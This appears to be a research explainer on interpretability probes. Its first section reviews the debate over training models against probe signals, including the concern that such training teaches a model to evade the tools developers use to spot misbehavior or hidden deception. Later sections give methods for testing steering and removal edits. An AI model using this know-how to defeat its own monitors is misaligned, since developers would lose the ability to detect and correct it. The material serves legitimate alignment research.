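In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes his argument that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model arrived there or on the tools they use to find out. He says developers use those tools to learn that a model is misbehaving, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them, so developers would lose the tools where they need them most.

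Byrnes agrees about language models, unless interpretability tools someday become robust enough to withstand optimization, but defends a possible exception based on the human brain. A person can feel bad on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to beliefs. In Byrnes's account, that reward changes what the person wants but doesn't directly change the belief. Language models don't have separate parts for beliefs and desires, but running the probe on a frozen copy of the model achieves something similar, because training then can't change the activations that the probe reads for a given text.

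Libon and colleagues see their results as evidence against a categorical ban, since new probes still detected harmfulness and dishonesty after training. But training a new probe is a different safeguard from relying on the existing one. Fel and colleagues' results support Mowshowitz's view of the existing probe when its score is used as a loss, and they support Libon and colleagues' view of new probes. When Fel and colleagues used the score only as a reward, the existing probe also largely kept working.

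*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of this research, proposes a less strict rule. It argues that all alignment training optimizes some imperfect measure, so probes should not be excluded in advance. Under its rule, developers can train on a probe if they keep other measures for validation that are not correlated with it. This condition is hard to verify, because probes for the same concept may miss the same cases or degrade together.

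Researchers also disagree about refitting the probe. Some expect refitting to do more harm than keeping the probe frozen, because it optimizes the model against every probe one could fit instead of just one. Libon and colleagues found slight signs of this when they retrained the probe from scratch at every step. Some later layers became harder to probe, although the best layer was hardly affected. The review also mentions a reinforcement learning study in which periodic retraining made little difference to the model's honesty, so the large benefit Libon and colleagues found may be specific to using the score as a loss.

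A model's behavior may get worse even if a concept stays decodable. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines models after further training on harmless data. In every case where this training made a model refuse fewer harmful requests, the original probe still separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

The experiments so far are also too short to show what would happen under the much longer training that commercial models undergo, and most use models with at most 14 billion parameters. They concern concepts such as toxicity and harmfulness, for which it is easy to collect the labeled examples needed to fit a new probe after training. Developers may have no examples to label if a model has learned to deceive them in ways they haven't noticed.

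## Tests to run before intervening with a probe direction

An edit should change the target concept and leave everything else alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) turns these two requirements into scores for comparing editing methods.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues edited BERT's activations in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to fill the blank with "locks" or "lock". The correct verb is "locks" because the subject, "boy", is singular. The nearer noun, "keys", shouldn't affect the choice. The researchers designed each edit to either reverse or remove the subject's number.

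Completeness measures how fully an edit achieves its aim, and selectivity measures how little it changes the other noun's number. (Hewitt and Liang used "selectivity" for something else, the gap between real and control tasks.) Both scores come from probes applied to the edited activation. Suppose that after the edit, one probe gives a probability p that the subject is plural. Another probe's probability that the other noun is plural moves from q to q′. Then

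completeness (singular to plural) = p

completeness (removal) = 1 − 2·|p − 0.5|

selectivity = 1 − |q′ − q| / max(q, 1 − q)

If an edit from singular to plural gives p = 0.9 and lowers q from 0.8 to 0.6, its completeness is 0.9 and its selectivity is 0.75. The harmonic mean of the two, which Canby and colleagues call reliability, is about 0.82. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its completeness and reliability are close to zero.

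The probe used to make an edit can't also be used to verify it, so the researchers trained separate validation probes. They used 40% of the sentences to train the probes for editing, another 40% to train the validation probes, and the rest for testing. In the validation probes' training data, they made the grammatical number of the two nouns independent. Otherwise, a validation probe for the subject's number might partly rely on the other noun's number.

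The table shows the results in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers as INLP but moves the activation to the other side of their boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. The gradient methods adjust the activation until a nonlinear probe predicts the opposite grammatical number.

| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
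| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlterRep | Reverse | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient methods | Reverse | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.40 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| INLP | Remove | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Remove | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep in the first nine layers, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three. More reliable edits tended to change BERT's choice of verb more often. Canby and colleagues conclude that removal may not be an effective way to study what a model uses.

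The low completeness of removal is weaker evidence that the concept survived than it seems. A perfect score requires the validation probe to output 0.5 for every sentence, but that probe was never trained on edited activations. Suppose it outputs 0.9 for half of the singular subjects and half of the plural ones, and 0.1 for the rest. Its outputs are then unrelated to the subject's number, yet completeness is only 0.2. Canby and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that no real sentence has a subject without a number, so nothing in the validation probe's training data resembles a successful removal. Testing whether the concept is still there requires a probe trained on the edited activations.

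*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) reports higher reliability than these methods on the same measures, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Its method makes the edit by following the gradient of the difference between two words' logits, such as "are" minus "is", instead of using a probe. In the last layer, this gradient is the difference between the two words' output vectors.

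The scores still depend on probes, so they miss anything those probes miss. The method also pushes the model directly toward the word "are", so a switch to "are" is not evidence that the model normally uses the subject's number to choose a verb.

### Scoring the output and checking the apparatus

The main result of a test should come from the model's output, scored without any probe. For sentiment, this could be the log odds of "great" against "terrible", or ratings of the generated text by people or another model. It helps to report log odds alongside counts of changed answers, because log odds can reveal shifts too small to change a single word.

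If steering doesn't change the output, the experiment may be at fault. To check for this in their study of reasoning puzzles, Han and colleagues first steered at the position where the model writes its answer, where an edit should have an obvious effect. It changed none of 400 answers, so they called their steering results uninterpretable instead of reporting that the model ignores the direction. But in a related test, swapping the whole activation made the model mention the intended candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position.

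### Random directions of equal size

Any sufficiently large edit changes the output, so the effect of a probe direction should be judged against the effect of random directions. For steering, each random vector should have the same length as the probe vector or, better, an equally large side effect on neutral text.

Random-direction controls need more care when testing removal, because projecting out a random direction barely changes the activation. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) therefore scaled up each random edit until it changed the activation as much as the real one. Removing the real direction hurt spatial tasks by 15.2 percentage points more than logic tasks. The same difference averaged −1.9 points across 20 random directions, none of which matched the real direction.

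A control that matches only the number of deleted components is weaker. In another test by Tiwari and colleagues, projecting out the whole truth-probe direction flipped 18.1% of the model's answers. Deleting 16 random autoencoder features flipped only 0.7%, but those features may also make up much less of the activation.

The number of random directions limits how strong the evidence can be. If the probe direction has a larger effect than all 20 random directions, the p-value is 1/21, or about 5%. With 99 random directions, it can reach 1%. A low p-value still doesn't rule out a confound, because a direction for comedy would probably also change the sentiment of movie reviews more than a random direction does.

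### Dose-response curves

Testing several strengths in both directions helps separate a specific effect from general damage. For a small push of strength α, the change in the output is approximately

e(α) = aα + bα²

Reversing the push changes the sign of only the first term, so half the difference between e(α) and e(−α) isolates the part of the effect that depends on the sign. Suppose pushing toward "negative" raises the log odds of a negative review by 0.5, and pushing the opposite way also raises them by 0.3. Then only 0.1 of the original 0.5 depends on the sign, and the other 0.4 would occur with a push in either direction.

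In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), pushing along a refusal direction controlled whether the model opened its answer with a refusal. But pushing along a direction that predicts correct answers had similar effects whether the push was positive or negative, and the few answers that changed were mostly to the same few borderline questions.

If steering has little effect across a range of strengths, its failure at one strength wasn't just bad luck. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered whether a statement was true with perfect accuracy, but in one condition, steering along such a direction left the share of truthful answers between 21.4% and 22.6% over an eightfold range of strengths, against a baseline of about 20%. The paper also reports a version that chose the sign of each push from the correct label, in case pushes in one fixed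 direction were canceling out across questions. The largest push in the original range was only 8.6% of a typical activation's length, so the flat result doesn't show whether much stronger steering would work.

*Lagged Coupling* (2026) combines the two controls. It sets the range of strengths in advance, which guards against choosing a convenient one after seeing the results, and compares each result with random edits of the same length.

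A steep curve of effect against intervention strength is also a warning, because a result at one strength may not hold at a slightly different one. In Liquid, one of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, removing 50% of the direction's component from a block of layers hurt spatial tasks by 5.6 points more than logic tasks. Removing 55% raised this difference to 40 points, and removing all of it damaged both kinds of task. A test at only one of these strengths could have suggested that the intervention hurts spatial tasks slightly more than logic tasks, that it hurts them much more, or that it damages both.

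### New prompts and unrelated abilities

Choosing the layer and strength on the same prompts used to measure the effect inflates the result. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by choosing strengths on 125 prompts and testing them on 125 others. The effect persisted in two of the models, at 19 to 20 points in one and 9.6 in the other, but Liquid remained very sensitive to the strength.

The new prompts should also differ in type from the probe's training data. Bajwa and Poesio gave more weight to new types of data than to held-out examples of the original type, partly because earlier truth probes had failed on changes as simple as adding a negation. A sentiment direction from movie reviews should therefore also be tested on restaurant reviews, reviews with negated adjectives, and prompts with different instructions.

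Neutral text is good for measuring general side effects, but it may not reveal the loss of a particular skill. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) sets pass conditions in advance and checks five abilities after a direction is removed: general knowledge, arithmetic, coding, conversation, and answering harmless requests without refusing. It also requires the probe to score at least 10 percentage points higher than one that reads only the input embeddings, which helps rule out probes that merely recognize words.

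### Swaps and the subspace illusion

An interchange intervention keeps the probe score within its natural range, but the edited activation as a whole can still be one the model never reaches. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such an intervention can appear to reveal how a model works while affecting its output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion.

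Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and it calculates

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third unit carries the signal from input to output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping only the score along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the base's hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The swap seems to have transferred the input, although the third unit did not change. The scores differed because of the first unit, and the swap added part of that difference to the second unit.

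Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying who John gives something to. The right next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. To predict it, the model relies partly on whether the repeated name came first or second. They used Distributed Alignment Search to find a direction for this position inside an MLP, and another in the residual stream just after the same layer.

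In the table, a 100% reduction in the log odds means that, on average, the model no longer prefers the correct name. The "ignored part" is the component of the direction that can't affect the relevant later computation.

| Where | What the swap replaces | Reduction in log odds | Answers changed to the wrong name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the MLP | Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| | The same without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
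| | The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream | Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| | The same without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| | The whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Inside the MLP, most of the direction's effect disappears without the part that the output matrix ignores, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Illusions are easy to find in an MLP because its output matrix here maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They recommend searching in the residual stream and testing how a direction works beyond its effect on the final output.

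Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that these results reflect how distributed representations work, and that real activations generally vary along directions the next computation ignores. They also object that changing 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, and that Makelov and colleagues invited overfitting in a related experiment by training each direction on a single pair of facts.

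Their most technical objection is that the check would also reject the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the signal. Removing the ignored part of that unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the output is 5 again if we rescale the shortened vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do. The illusory direction then also gives 5, because both directions become (0, 2, 1)/√5. So the check doesn't distinguish the real direction from the illusory one in this network.

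The dispute is partly about what counts as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out, though they consider this unlikely. An unusual pathway may be acceptable to someone who only wants to steer, if the edit works reliably. The pathway matters more for removal, because deleting a direction the model doesn't normally use won't stop the normal computation.

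*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes comparing each swap with a swap of the whole activation at the same place. This comparison requires no training. The paper proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the toy network, swapping along (1, 1, 0) and swapping the third unit each raise the output by 4, while swapping along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4. The total is 4, the same as the effect of swapping the whole activation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if another part has an opposing effect.

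Training that rewards a larger effect tends to find such parts. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, editing along a learned direction just before the output moved the log odds three times as far as replacing the whole activation did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole activation instead of maximizing the change, most of the excess disappeared. Ordinary probe training doesn't reward the effect of an edit, but trying many probes and keeping the one with the largest effect could cause the same problem.

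This comparison would flag the MLP direction in GPT-2 but not the illusory direction in the toy network, where both swaps change the output by 4. Detecting the illusory direction would require inspecting the edited activation, where the second unit is 2 even though it is 0 for every real input.

### When a probe finds a handle and when it doesn't

Zhang and colleagues applied several of these tests to models trained on both text and images. They wanted to know whether the models use something learned from images to solve spatial problems described only in words. Their direction was the difference between the average text representation and the average image representation. They projected it out while the models followed written navigation instructions or evaluated logical expressions.

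The paper calls its tests a four-check protocol, although its main description lists three primary checks and two supporting ones. The primary checks are that removing the direction hurts spatial tasks more than logic tasks, has a larger effect than removing random directions, and works best in a narrow range of layers. The supporting checks are whether the damage grows with a task's spatial demands and whether strengthening or restoring the direction reduces the damage.

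The table compares Chameleon-7B with the understanding path of BAGEL, a model that has separate paths for understanding and generating images. The probe uses only the activation's score along the direction to predict whether the text is a navigation problem or a logical expression.

| | Chameleon-7B | BAGEL, understanding path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe accuracy | 100% | 73% |
| Standard deviations above random directions | At most 1.0 | 2.65 |
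| Extra damage to spatial tasks when the direction is removed | 33.2 points | −7.3 points (not significant) |

In Chameleon, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 points and raised logic accuracy by 5.6. In BAGEL, removing one direction had no selective effect. Removing 16 did lower accuracy, but by more on logic (32.3 points) than on spatial tasks (19.7). A direction computed from BAGEL's image-generation path did have a selective effect, of 16.8 points.

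The probe results would have predicted this outcome poorly. The probe outperformed random directions by more in BAGEL, where the edit failed, than in Chameleon. In Chameleon, random directions also distinguished the two tasks well, presumably because the texts use such different words.

Chameleon's navigation accuracy fell from 42% to about 14% after the edit, on questions with two possible answers. Guessing would give about 50%, so some of the drop may reflect unusable answers rather than lost spatial reasoning. Comparing the log odds of the two answers would help separate these explanations.

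Removal and steering need separate tests because a direction that works for one may not work for the other. In Qwen3-VL-8B, projecting out a direction at the most sensitive layer lowered accuracy on a spatial task by 75.7 points, but adding it at that layer changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points on any task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model already makes full use of this signal. Earlier experiments with necessity checks found the reverse, where adding a direction steered a behavior but removing the direction left the behavior intact.

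### What each test can catch

| Test | Failures it can catch | Failures it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editing a nuisance in the text | The probe reads a correlate | Nuisances nobody identified; information the model doesn't use |
| Swapping the whole activation | A layer or token where edits have no effect | A poor direction at a good location |
| Swapping only the score along the direction | A direction that later layers ignore | Pathways the model doesn't normally use |
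| Random directions of equal size | Damage that any edit would cause | A direction for a correlated concept |
| Several strengths and both signs | General damage; a lucky or badly chosen strength | A correlate with an equally steady effect |
| Scoring the output without the probe | A better score with unchanged behavior | Mistakes by the judge; behavior outside the test |
| Neutral text and unrelated tasks | Side effects and lost abilities | Damage to abilities nobody tested |
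| New prompts and formats | Overfitting to the wording or to the chosen settings | Failures in other formats |
| Newly trained probes after removal | Traces of the concept along other directions | Traces these probes can't learn; recovery in later layers |

### A worked test for a sentiment probe

Suppose a team has a sentiment probe and wants to know whether adding its direction makes a model write more negative reviews, and whether deleting that direction stops the model from using sentiment. The numbers below are made up, and the right limits depend on what is at stake.

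1. Collect 4,000 movie reviews in which comedies and dramas are equally often positive. Use 2,000 to fit directions, 1,000 to choose settings and 1,000 for the final test, keeping all reviews of a film in the same group. Add restaurant reviews as a new format, and pairs of movie reviews in which only the genre differs.

2. Fit a regularized probe and the mean difference at several layers of the residual stream. Reject any probe whose score changes substantially when only the genre does.

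3. Swap whole activations between positive and negative reviews. If the model's next words don't follow the source review, try another layer or token. Then swap only the score along each direction, and check that the edited activations resemble real ones.

4. Choose the strength for each steering vector that produces the agreed side effect on neutral text. Do the same for 99 random vectors. For removal, prepare 99 random edits that change the activations by the same amount as the real one.

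5. Write down the pass conditions, then run the final test once.

For steering, the direction passes if all of the following are true:

- It shifts the log odds toward negative words more than any of the random vectors does.
- The effect grows over at least four strengths and reverses with the sign.
- Readers who don't know which reviews were steered rate them as more negative, but equally fluent and faithful to the plot.
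- The effect also appears in restaurant reviews.

For removal, the conditions are different:

- New linear probes are at chance on new reviews, both overall and within each genre. The team also trains nonlinear probes and probes on later layers, to see what remains or returns.
- The difference in the model's log odds between positive and negative reviews falls by at least 70%. Making every review sound negative doesn't count.
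- None of the random edits has a comparable effect.
- The model can still identify the genre and summarize the plot.

If the team only wants to share activations that don't reveal sentiment to a linear classifier, the conditions about the model's output don't apply.

The main results might look like this:

| Edit | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the probe direction | Shift in log odds toward negative words | 0.6 |
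| Add the mean difference | The same | 1.1 |
| Add the strongest random vector | The same | 0.2 |
| No removal | Gap in log odds between positive and negative reviews | 6.0 |
| Project out the probe direction | The same gap; AUROC of a new linear probe | 5.4; 0.93 |
| Apply LEACE | The same gap; AUROC of a new linear probe | 1.5; 0.51 |

The probe direction passes for steering if it meets the remaining steering conditions, but the team should use the mean difference because it has almost twice the effect at the same level of side effects. The probe direction fails both measures for removal. LEACE reduces the gap by 75%, so the team can use it if it meets the other removal conditions. The team can still use the probe to detect sentiment, for example to decide which reviews to edit.
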